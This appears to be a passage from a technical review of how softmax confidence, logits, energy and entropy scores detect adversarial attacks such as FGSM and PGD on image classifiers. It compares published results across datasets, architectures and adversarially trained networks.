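The response profile had a clear advantage on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, but its advantage was smaller and less consistent elsewhere. The detector trained on PGD gives the fairer comparison, because a defender may not have examples of the attack in advance. In three of the nine combinations of dataset and model, that detector did slightly worse than MSP, which needs no training on attacked images.

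These MSP results look much better than those of Kalita and Singh, but the two studies may have used the score in opposite directions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use MSP itself as their detection score and don't state whether a high or low value marks an attack. If a high value does, their results agree with the earlier finding that repeated steps make a network unusually confident. They also used a slightly smaller ε and half as many steps on STL-10, which may partly explain why MSP did worse there.

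Re-testing altered copies also improved the prompt-based detector. In a test against PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74.1% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate using statistics of the prompt categories. Adding the responses to altered copies raised this to 88.3%, and using all the features raised it to 92.9%. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for MSP, mainly because it processes four versions of each image.

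Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.824 for adaptive PGD, compared with 0.989 for ordinary PGD in the main tests. They don't report what share of the adaptive attacks still changed the prediction. In Kalita and Singh's experiment, that share ranged from 6% to 86%, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.824 could be one that attackers can evade easily or one that makes most evasive attacks fail.

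## Do the logits hold evidence that the softmax hides?

A PGD image and an easy clean photograph can both receive a confidence close to 1. Their logits may still differ, because the softmax removes the overall level of the logits and squeezes large differences between them into a tiny range of probabilities.

### Level and lead

The softmax ignores the level because a constant c added to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels:

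exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) · exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) · Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers every difference between two logits, but no calculation on the probabilities can recover the level.

Saturation, the squeezing of large logit differences, is a milder problem. Suppose one of ten classes leads the other nine, which are tied. With a logit lead of 10, the MSP is 0.9996. With a lead of 50, it falls short of 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. In exact arithmetic, a larger lead would still give a higher MSP. But single precision, the usual format for neural networks, rounds the MSP to exactly 1 once the lead passes about 19, so all images beyond that point tie. Computing the logit margin directly avoids these ties.

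The energy score keeps the level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it for recognizing images unlike the training data. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Adding c to every logit lowers the energy by c. Energy is also related to confidence by ln(MSP) = E(x) + z_max, where z_max is the largest logit. For a confident prediction, ln(MSP) is close to zero, so the energy is almost exactly −z_max.

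| Image | Top logit | Other nine logits | Lead | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 each | 10 | 0.9996 | −12.0 |
| B | 52 | 2 each | 50 | 1.0000 | −52.0 |
| C | 52 | 42 each | 10 | 0.9996 | −52.0 |

Images A and C have identical softmax profiles, but their energies are 40 apart. B and C have nearly the same energy, although one image's lead is five times the other's. Energy therefore adds information to the softmax profile but does not replace it.

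Liu and colleagues give a real pair of this kind. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, a kind of image absent from its training data, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted across six test sets fell from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets.

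### Logits that no photograph reaches

The best-known evidence that logits can expose an attack comes from attacks that run far longer than they need to. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) took a picture that a ResNet-50 classified as an arctic fox with 0.99 confidence and made three versions that it classified as a radio. All three had a confidence of 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine picture in the ImageNet validation set was about 52 on this network, and the highest for the class "radio" was about 23.

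These numbers are as large as they are because the attack repeatedly moved the pixels along the gradient of the target class's logit and required only that the result be a valid image. Ozbulak and colleagues expected that a penalty on visible changes would not alter the logits they reached. But a hard limit such as 8/255 caps how much each pixel can change any logit.

They also raised the logits of two wrong classes together. The confidence then depends almost entirely on the difference between those two logits, so logits of 100 and 99.6 give the same near-even split as logits of 10 and 9.6. In a test with 2,000 images made on VGG-16, the confidence stayed at roughly 0.6 while a growing share of the images also fooled ResNet-50. From the softmax output alone, they would have looked like weak attacks that had barely crossed a decision boundary.

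The same team turned the observation into a detector in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. For each class, it collects the top logits of correctly classified training images and finds the 25th and 75th percentiles, Q₁ and Q₃. It flags a new image if the top logit exceeds

Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

The difference Q₃ − Q₁ is the interquartile range. If Q₁ and Q₃ for "radio" were 10 and 14, the threshold at k = 3 would be 26. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which varied a good deal between classes and networks, and it needs no attacked images.

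| Dataset and network | Values per image | Genuine images flagged at k = 3 | Smallest k that flags none | Logit range above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 784 | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 3,072 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 150,528 | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 268,203 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

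The false alarm rates are very low. The last column is based on the most extreme attacked image the researchers could make for each class, and gives the share of the range from zero to that image's logit that lies above the threshold. They had set the threshold at the smallest k that flags no genuine image. The paper presents this figure as the approximate share of attacks detected, but it takes only one attack per class into account. If the most extreme attack reaches 100 and the threshold is 25, the figure is 75%, even if every other attack stops at 20 and goes undetected.

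The figure rises with image resolution because the most extreme logits grow, about sevenfold from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and 200-fold from MNIST to ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument predicts such growth, since perturbing each extra pixel adds a small amount to the change in the logits. But the networks changed along with the image sizes, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ by four points at the same resolution, so the table can't isolate the effect of resolution.

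These tests used the basic iterative method and C&W attacks. The researchers left out single-step FGSM because the iterative version is stronger. They conceded that an informed attacker can evade detection by keeping the logit under the threshold, and they offered the rule as a first filter that needs little computation.

### Where one FGSM step leaves the logits

FGSM images don't have to produce extreme logits, and on MNIST they did the reverse. Aigrain and Detyniecki recorded the largest logit for clean images and for attacked images that their network got wrong:

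| Images | Largest logit, mean ± spread |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 ± 5.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| FGSM | 8.8 ± 2.6 |
| DeepFool | 3.4 ± 2.3 |

If the clean values followed a normal curve with this mean and spread, the interquartile rule at k = 2.2 would put its threshold near 35. The mean for FGSM images is about ten standard deviations of the FGSM values below that. A rule that flags low top logits instead would do far better. Under the same assumption, its AUROC against FGSM would be about 0.91, compared with the 0.856 that Aigrain and Detyniecki measured for MSP. The level of the top logit therefore seems to hold some evidence about FGSM here, though this is a rough estimate for one network.

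The earlier five-class example shows why a single step can lower the top logit. FGSM lowers the correct class's logit and raises a rival's, which starts lower. The top logit is 6 on the clean image, 3.5 at the decision boundary and 5 at ε = 0.25, and the corresponding energies are −6.03, −4.28 and −5.07. The energy returns to its clean value at ε ≈ 0.33, almost exactly where the confidence does. In this example, energy would give a detector practically no information beyond what MSP provides.

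For iterated attacks, the loss itself shows where the energy is heading. Writing out −ln p_y gives

J = −z_y − E(x)

An untargeted attack can therefore raise the loss by lowering the correct logit, by lowering the energy, or both. Once the image is misclassified, the attack lowers the energy mostly by raising the wrong class's logit, and it can keep doing so until it runs out of steps or reaches its perturbation limit.

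In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) tested a standard network on a small subset of ImageNet. After 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, the attacked images had so much lower energy than the natural ones that the two distributions hardly overlapped, and more steps lowered the energy further. Unfamiliar images usually have high energy, so a detector built for them flags high energy and would miss these attacks. Beadini and Masi flagged low energy instead.

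That reversal also works for MSP. In Kalita and Singh's CIFAR-10 tests, energy had no advantage over MSP, and the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.004. On those networks, PGD apparently raised both the top logit and its lead over the other logits, so the level of the logits added nothing to what could be learned from the confidence.

The direction of the energy shift also depends on the attack. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found that untargeted attacks lower the energy and targeted ones raise it. One possible reason is that a targeted attack minimizes the loss −z_t − E(x), where t is the chosen class, and raising the energy reduces this loss. At first, that means lowering the logit of the class that currently leads. The loss also cannot fall below zero, so an enormous logit would reduce it little further. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025)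 compared ten attacks at 8/255, including FGSM, and again found different energy shifts for different attacks on networks without adversarial training.

An attacker can also deliberately control the energy. Beadini and Masi's evasive attack maximizes J + λE(x), where λ sets the weight given to high energy. Substituting the formula for J turns this into −z_y − (1 − λ)E(x). At λ = 1 the energy term disappears, so the attack only lowers the correct class's logit, and raising the other logits does not increase the objective. Such attacks fooled the classifier while keeping the energy close to that of natural images.

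### A detector trained on every logit

Energy, MSP and the top logit each reduce the logits to one number, and a single cutoff can flag only the values above it or only those below it. Aigrain and Detyniecki instead gave all ten logits to a small network with three layers of 128 units, and trained it to predict whether the classifier's answer was right. The training set held 5,000 clean images and 700 images from each of eight other sources: ordinary errors, FGSM, the basic iterative method, DeepFool, two kinds of random noise and two unrelated image collections. Attacked images were included only if the attack had changed the prediction to a wrong one.

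| Dataset | Attack | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, network on all logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.856 | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Basic iterative method | 0.760 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative method | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.890 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows for the basic iterative method and DeepFool show the main benefit. MSP detected DeepFool well, but it tended to give images attacked with the iterative method higher confidence than clean ones. The trained network detected both attacks, though it did worse than MSP on DeepFool. Uelwer and colleagues' SVM, which also used all the class scores, had a similar advantage on mixed attacks.

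FGSM images remained hard to detect on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the trained network accepted 55.7% of FGSM images, compared with 8.7% on MNIST.

A combination of logits can reveal an attack even when each logit looks normal on its own. Suppose that on clean images the lowest logit is always about minus half the highest, so that one image has 18 and −9 and another has 10 and −5. An attacked image has 12 and −8. Its highest logit, its lowest logit and the distance between them all fall inside the clean range. But the highest plus twice the lowest is about 0 for every clean image and −4 for this one, and a trained detector can learn that rule. The softmax would remove this evidence, because adding 4/3 to every logit of the attacked image gives 13.3 and −6.7, which fits the clean pattern, and leaves the softmax profile unchanged.

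On MNIST, Aigrain and Detyniecki plotted each image's lowest logit against its highest and found that correctly classified images tended to have higher values for both. The separation disappeared when they plotted the smallest and largest softmax values instead.

Their AUROC figures don't prove that the level of the logits caused the improvement, because the comparison with MSP changes three things at once. The detector gets logits instead of probabilities and ten numbers instead of one, and it is trained on the same attacks it is later tested on.

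Comparing logits with log-probabilities would settle the question, because log-probabilities keep every difference between logits and lose only their overall level. An experimenter could train the same small network twice on the same images, once on the logits and once on log-probabilities computed in double precision, and test both on an attack left out of training. If both did equally well, the sorted softmax profile would lack only numerical precision and the class each probability belongs to.

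The answer may depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared MSP, the largest logit and energy as signs of unfamiliar images. Their ranking differed between ResNet-50d, MobileNetV3 and a Swin Transformer. The number of lower-ranked logits worth including, and whether to add or subtract them, also differed. A rule fitted to one network's logits would need refitting for another.

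## Does the signal carry over to other models and datasets?

Low confidence is a sign of FGSM on most of the networks researchers have tested. The strength of the signal depends on the network and the dataset, and a threshold chosen for one network can be useless on another. Networks trained on attacked images also behave differently.

### Two transformers with the same accuracy

Lemarchant and colleagues measured softmax entropy on 10,000 ImageNet images for five vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Three were plain Vision Transformers (ViTs), and two were T2T-ViTs, which add a structure like that of older convolutional networks.

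One network of each kind makes a useful comparison because the two are about the same size and equally accurate on clean images. The table gives the share of images for which the correct class ranked first and the share for which it ranked in the top five.

| Attack | ViT-S/16, first | T2T-ViT-t, first | ViT-S/16, top five | T2T-ViT-t, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 81.4% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
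| C&W | 24.9% | 26.2% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 51.4% | 44.4% | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 46.1% | 37.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.031 | 8.9% | 30.8% | 36.3% | 52.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.062 | 10.6% | 30.3% | 36.8% | 51.6% |

FGSM damaged ViT-S/16 far more than T2T-ViT-t, but the change in entropy was much clearer in T2T-ViT-t. The plain ViTs put almost all the probability on one class, so their entropy was near zero on clean images and mostly stayed there under attack. The T2T-ViTs had an entropy of about 2 on clean images, equivalent to an even choice among seven classes, and it rose further under attack. Even for the T2T-ViTs, Lemarchant and colleagues concluded that relying on entropy alone would mean heavy compromises in accuracy or false alarms.

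They could not explain why the plain ViTs and the T2T-ViTs differed. One possible cause is training, since the plain ViTs were pretrained on a much larger image collection and the T2T-ViTs were not. The scale of the logits may also matter, since larger logits leave fewer attacked images in the flat part of the path.

The entropy also tracked the size of the perturbation more closely than the success of the attack. PGD at ε = 0.01, about 2.5 gray levels, fooled both networks more often than FGSM at 8 levels but affected the entropy less. Doubling the FGSM step barely changed either network's accuracy but made the attack easier to detect from the entropy.

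Lemarchant and colleagues measured such changes with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two histograms coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. They compared histograms of the distance across the image over which each part of the network relates patches. For the most responsive part of ViT-S/16, the coefficient between clean and FGSM images fell from 0.97 to 0.85 when ε doubled. In T2T-ViT-t it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Under PGD and C&W, it stayed at or above 0.99 for both networks at every setting. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers picked the most responsive part after seeing the results.

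C&W's weak signal here is surprising, because low confidence detected the attack almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. The top-five figures show that the correct class usually stayed near the top, as expected from an attack that stops just past the boundary. But a near-tie between two classes adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy. In a T2T-ViT, whose clean entropy is already about 2 and could be as high as 6.9, that increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between images. The margin between the top two probabilities might have detected the attack better. On the plain ViTs, a real tie should still have been noticeable, so many of the C&W images there had probably moved past that point.

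### Sixteen detectors on three datasets

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 scores that need no change to the classifier, most of which other researchers had designed to recognize images unlike the training data. The FGSM budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC against FGSM for seven of the scores.

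| Score | Based on | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probabilities | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.705 |
| GEN, a variant of entropy | probabilities | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.733 |
| KL matching, distance from typical outputs | probabilities | 0.660 | 0.808 | 0.716 |
| Largest logit | logits | 0.810 | 0.876 | 0.742 |
| Energy | logits | 0.810 | 0.881 | 0.744 |
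| ODIN | softened probabilities | 0.832 | 0.902 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | hidden layers | 0.792 | 0.513 | 0.529 |

The signal is present on all three datasets. Of the 16 scores, ViM (which combines hidden-layer activations with logits) did best on CIFAR-10, ODIN on CIFAR-100 and energy on ImageNet. MSP ranked fifth, ninth and eleventh, but it was never more than about 0.05 behind the best, so the choice of output score matters less than the defender's network and dataset.

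A score that works on one dataset can do poorly on another. In detecting FGSM, the Mahalanobis distance was close to MSP on CIFAR-10 but barely better than guessing on the other two datasets. The same score detected PGD on ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.9995, so the hidden layers of that ResNet-50 did contain evidence of at least some attacks.

The drop in most scores on ImageNet could be due to the different network, the larger images, the greater number of possible labels, or the value of ε, which was half as large. The paper also lists results for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for a Swin Transformer, which could have helped separate these causes. But the two sets of results are identical to two decimal places for every detector and attack, so at least one must be a copying error.

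The MSP results for other attacks change even more between datasets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.705 |
| DeepFool | 0.869 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| PGD | 0.436 | 0.270 | 0.041 |

Attacks that stop near the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, are the easiest to detect on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they were harder to detect than FGSM. An image on the boundary between two classes has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of at most 0.5. Few clean CIFAR-10 images have a confidence that low, but a classifier with 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds or objects, is often unsure between two or three labels even on clean images. This is consistent with the weak C&W signal in the transformers, and it means that high detection rates for these attacks on small datasets are a poor guide to the rates on larger ones.

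The failure against PGD carried over more reliably than any of the successes. Kalita and Singh found the same failure across 14 CIFAR-10 networks, and here MSP ranked PGD images the wrong way round on all three datasets.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

A detector's threshold marks the edge of the normal range for clean images, and that range belongs to a particular network and dataset.

The maximum entropy depends on the number of classes. With ten classes it is 2.3 nats, so an entropy of 2 on clean images, which is normal for a T2T-ViT on ImageNet, would be close to a uniform guess on CIFAR-10. Dividing by ln K, where K is the number of classes, puts both datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, but the values still aren't comparable because they also depend on the model. On ImageNet, the T2T-ViTs have a normalized clean entropy of about 0.29, while the plain ViTs are near zero despite having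 almost the same accuracy.

Accuracy also affects the clean profile. If a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its predictions at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, its average MSP equals its accuracy. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, ordinary ResNet-18s classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. If they were perfectly calibrated, their average MSP would be about 18 points lower on CIFAR-100. Real networks are usually overconfident, and by different amounts, so the accuracies alone don't determine the actual difference.

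Calibration can also vary while accuracy stays fixed. Halving all the logits in the earlier five-class example changes no labels, but it lowers the clean image's MSP from 0.972 to 0.771 and raises its entropy from 0.15 to 0.82 nats. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept the image before the change and flag it afterward.

Training methods can have an effect of that size. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a network to give most of the probability to the correct class and spread the rest over all classes. If 10% is spread this way, a network that matched its targets perfectly would have an entropy of 0.5 nats with ten classes and 1.0 with 1,000. Without smoothing, its entropy would be zero.

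An operator can reset the threshold for a new network without any attacked images, by running clean images through that network and setting the threshold at the same percentile of their scores as on the original network. This restores the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. In FGSM tests by Lorenz and colleagues, when one of MSP's two error rates (missed attacks or false alarms) was held at 5%, the other was 67% on CIFAR-10, 48% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet.

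The clean images must also come from outside the training set. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* tracked the largest logits of networks trained on attacked images. Late in training, these logits became high on the training images but stayed mostly low on test images, with a long tail of higher values. A threshold based on the training images would therefore flag too many new clean images.

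### Networks trained on attacked images

Adversarial training generates attacks on the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. It changes the clean profile more than any choice discussed so far. The logit study compared adversarially trained and ordinary ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Logit margins in the adversarially trained networks were most often close to zero and rarely exceeded five, while those in the ordinary networks were much larger. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.5% to 74.0% but raised accuracy under strong attacks from zero to 41.5%.

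Ordinary and adversarially trained networks were also confident about different images. The researchers ranked the test images of each class by each network's confidence. The ranks of 11.8% of images differed by more than half the possible range between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. Adversarial training would therefore change which clean images a low-confidence rule flags, as well as how many.

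Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022). They took 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of such models, and trained an ordinary version of each architecture for comparison. Some of the RobustBench models had been trained with extra data, but the ordinary versions were not, so adversarial training is not the only difference. The adversarially trained models were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, though not always better calibrated on clean images.

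The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models, for using low confidence to separate misclassified attacked images from correctly classified clean ones. The Square attack changes the image at random, without using gradients, until the label flips.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 0.84 | 0.92 |
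| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Square | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The rule had been useless against PGD, but adversarial training made it work. Adversarial training helped less against the Square attack, and Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used to train them. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the Square attack stops when the label flips, so it also leaves images near the decision boundary of an ordinary network, where low confidence already detects many of them.

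PGD always uses its full budget, which in an ordinary network pushes the image far past the decision boundary. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 10 and its label flips at ε = 1/255. The linear estimate puts the wrong class ahead by 70 at 8/255. Curvature would reduce that number, but the confidence would still be close to 1. In an adversarially trained network, the margin might be 1.5 and the flip point 6/255. The wrong class would then lead by only 0.5 at 8/255, which with two classes is a confidence of 62%.

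Individual models vary widely around the averages. Grabinski and colleagues compared pooling methods, which shrink the image's representation inside the network, and measured how well confidence identified errors under PGD. The AUROC was 0.09 for an ordinary network and 0.64 to 0.98 for adversarially trained ones. Members of the same team had developed the pooling method with the highest AUROC.

None of these tests used FGSM. But FGSM and PGD have more similar effects on adversarially trained networks, such as Mądry and colleagues', than on ordinary ones. Successful FGSM images should therefore also be fairly close to the boundary, and low confidence would probably detect them about as well as it detects PGD images.

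### When the margin measures distance

In an ordinary network, an image's logit margin is a poor indicator of its distance from the decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, found that the margin indicates this distance well in most adversarially trained networks. They call a network margin-consistent if sorting images by logit margin gives the same order as sorting them by distance to the boundary. They proved that a single margin threshold can separate the images an attack could flip from those it couldn't, at any ε, if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

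In real networks, ordering images by margin only approximately matches ordering them by distance to the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated each distance with an attack that searches for the nearest point on the boundary, then compared the two orderings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For 17 of 19 CIFAR-10 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82. At 0.82, the two orderings agree on about 91% of pairs of images. Using the margin to identify clean images that were vulnerable at 8/255 gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and only slightly weaker for five ImageNet models at 4/255.

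The two exceptions, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, came from training methods that try to increase the distance to the boundary directly, so a network can be robust without its margin being informative. A small additional network, trained on hidden-layer activations to estimate the distance, raised the values to 0.57 and 0.62.

These results also show most clearly how far thresholds can differ between models. For each model, Ngnawé and colleagues found the logit margin below which 95% of the vulnerable images lie. This threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across eight ResNet-18s, all adversarially trained for CIFAR-10 by different methods. An image with a margin of 5 would look safe on the network with the lowest threshold and vulnerable on the one with the highest, although the architecture, dataset and ε are the same.

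### Does low confidence on clean images help?

Adversarial training appears to make detection much easier, with AUROC rising from 0.52 to 0.92, though part of that rise comes from which images the attack flips.

The attacked set in that comparison contains every image that the network misclassified under attack, including those it got wrong beforehand. One ResNet-50 in Ngnawé and colleagues' tests was 87.0% accurate on clean images and 49.3% under attack, so about a quarter of its errors under attack were there already. Low confidence is a good indicator of such ordinary errors.

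A larger effect appears among the successful attacks. In an adversarially trained network, an attack with a limited budget succeeds only on images that were already close to the decision boundary and had small margins. The comparison with all correctly classified clean images is therefore between a vulnerable group and a mostly robust one.

A simplified model shows how much this could matter. Suppose clean logit margins are spread evenly from 0 to 8, and an attack always moves the margin by 2. It flips the quarter of images whose margins are below 2. An image that started at 0.5 ends with the wrong class ahead by 1.5, and one that started at 1.5 ends at 0.5. The margins of the successfully attacked images are still spread evenly from 0 to 2, as they were before the attack. A low-margin rule would have an AUROC of 0.875 against all clean images, but 0.5 against the clean versions of the attacked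 ones. Margins in real adversarially trained networks cluster near zero, which would lower the second AUROC because images that start closest to the boundary end up farthest past it.

The rule would also flag many clean images. With the margin threshold set to catch 95% of vulnerable images, the published accuracies and false positive rates imply that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study would flag roughly 37% to 43% of clean images, and the least robust would flag between 55% and 69%. Those rates may be acceptable for finding fragile predictions and sending them for a closer look, as Ngnawé and colleagues propose, but they are far too high for detecting attacks.

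An experimenter could measure what the attack itself adds by comparing each successfully attacked image with its own clean version, using FGSM and PGD on the same adversarially trained networks. If the AUROC stayed near 0.92, the attack itself would be lowering the confidence. If it fell toward 0.5, the detector would mostly be detecting images that were easy to attack.

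## Can the scores tell an attack from an ordinary difficult image?

An attack is only one possible cause of a flat softmax profile. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 can produce one, as can a blurred or noisy photograph, an image the network misclassifies, or an object outside its training classes. Most tests of FGSM detectors compare attacked images with ordinary test images, few of which are difficult in these ways.

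### What MSP was first used for

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced MSP as a simple score for finding ordinary errors and unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel dealt with attacks in a separate paper on early detection methods. The unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes and random noise for the CIFAR networks, and letters, handwritten characters, gray photographs and noise for MNIST.

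| Training dataset | Error rate | AUROC, errors | Mean confidence in errors | AUROC, unfamiliar images | Mean confidence in unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% | 0.91 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% | 0.96 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% | 0.90 | 63% |

The networks were often very confident when they were wrong. On images of pure Gaussian noise, the MNIST network's average confidence was 91%. MSP still worked because confidence in correct predictions was usually even closer to 100%. MSP ranks images well, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that the prediction is right.

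A rule that flags low-confidence images to catch attacks will also flag errors and unfamiliar images. Aigrain and Detyniecki tested all three kinds of image on the same networks. Their MNIST classifier made too few errors to study, so they covered part of each test image with a black patch and kept the images the classifier then got wrong. MSP separated these errors from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.863, almost the same as the 0.856 for successful FGSM attacks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, MSP flagged 65% of the patch errors but only 32% of the FGSM images.

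On the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.926 for handwritten digits and 0.924 for pictures of clothing, compared with 0.895 for FGSM. A detector tuned to catch FGSM would therefore flag at least as many harmless images of digits or clothing. For Gaussian noise, MSP's AUROC was 0.961 on the CIFAR-10 network but 0.241 on the MNIST network, which assigned higher confidence to noise than to digits.

### Why confidence falls on unfamiliar images

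*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why a network's confidence usually falls on images unlike its training data, even though nothing built into the network requires it to. Training produces hidden features that respond to the distinguishing parts of the known classes. An unfamiliar image tends to activate these features weakly, or in combinations that match no class well. Training also spreads the classes' weight vectors roughly evenly, so features that match every class poorly produce low confidence.

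Their simplified formula combines the two effects:

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (m + 1/(K − 1))))

Here K is the number of classes, s is the overall strength of the activations in the last hidden layer, and m measures how well their pattern matches the best class, from −1 to 1. With ten classes, a strength of 10 and a match of 0.9 give an MSP of 0.9996. Halving the strength lowers the MSP to 0.946, and also reducing the match to 0.5 lowers it to 0.70.

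Pearce and colleagues tested the role of the weight vectors by fixing them in different arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Every arrangement gave a test accuracy above 99%. Confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.989 when the vectors were evenly spread, but only 0.695 to 0.736 in three other arrangements. High accuracy on familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall on unfamiliar ones.

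Confidence can fail to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones because an unfamiliar image activates the features strongly and lands in a high-confidence region. It can also fail because the training data contain ambiguous images, so some familiar images rightly have low confidence. The hardest failure to fix is feature overlap, in which an unfamiliar image and a training image produce the same activations, so no score computed from that layer can separate them. In ResNet-18s trained on five small datasets, entropy detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for a density score on the last hidden layer. Pearce and colleagues attributed the remaining shortfall from a perfect score, 0.074, to feature overlap.

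They also state that their results do not cover adversarial examples. The formula suggests that the two cases differ because an unfamiliar image lacks the features of the known classes, whereas an attack can strengthen those of the wrong class. Increasing both the strength and the match pushes the MSP toward one, which is consistent with how PGD behaves in ordinary networks.

### Images with no single right answer

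A flat profile is the correct output for an image that could equally be a 3 or an 8. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes how to produce such images with generator networks, each of which learns two classes and draws pictures in between. The researchers trained four types of classifier on a mix of ordinary and ambiguous images, then measured how well 16 scores separated ordinary images from four difficult groups. One group combined images from four attacks. Another contained unfamiliar images, made by swapping MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures.

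| Difficult group | Entropy, MNIST | Entropy, Fashion-MNIST | Hidden-layer distance, MNIST | Hidden-layer distance, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Attacked | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Corrupted | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Entropy was much better at detecting ambiguous images than attacked ones. MSP and the probability margin gave AUROCs within 0.02 of entropy's in both cases, so using either instead would not have helped much.

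The hidden-layer score is the Mahalanobis distance from training images of the predicted class. Ambiguous images had smaller distances than ordinary ones, partly because the classifiers had trained on similar images. A flat profile with a small distance therefore points to ambiguity. But a large distance doesn't identify an attack, because corrupted and unfamiliar images had large distances too.

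Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, also warned that ambiguous images would set off an entropy detector. They tried to separate ambiguity from the network's lack of knowledge by running the network many times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. Their score, mutual information, is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs.

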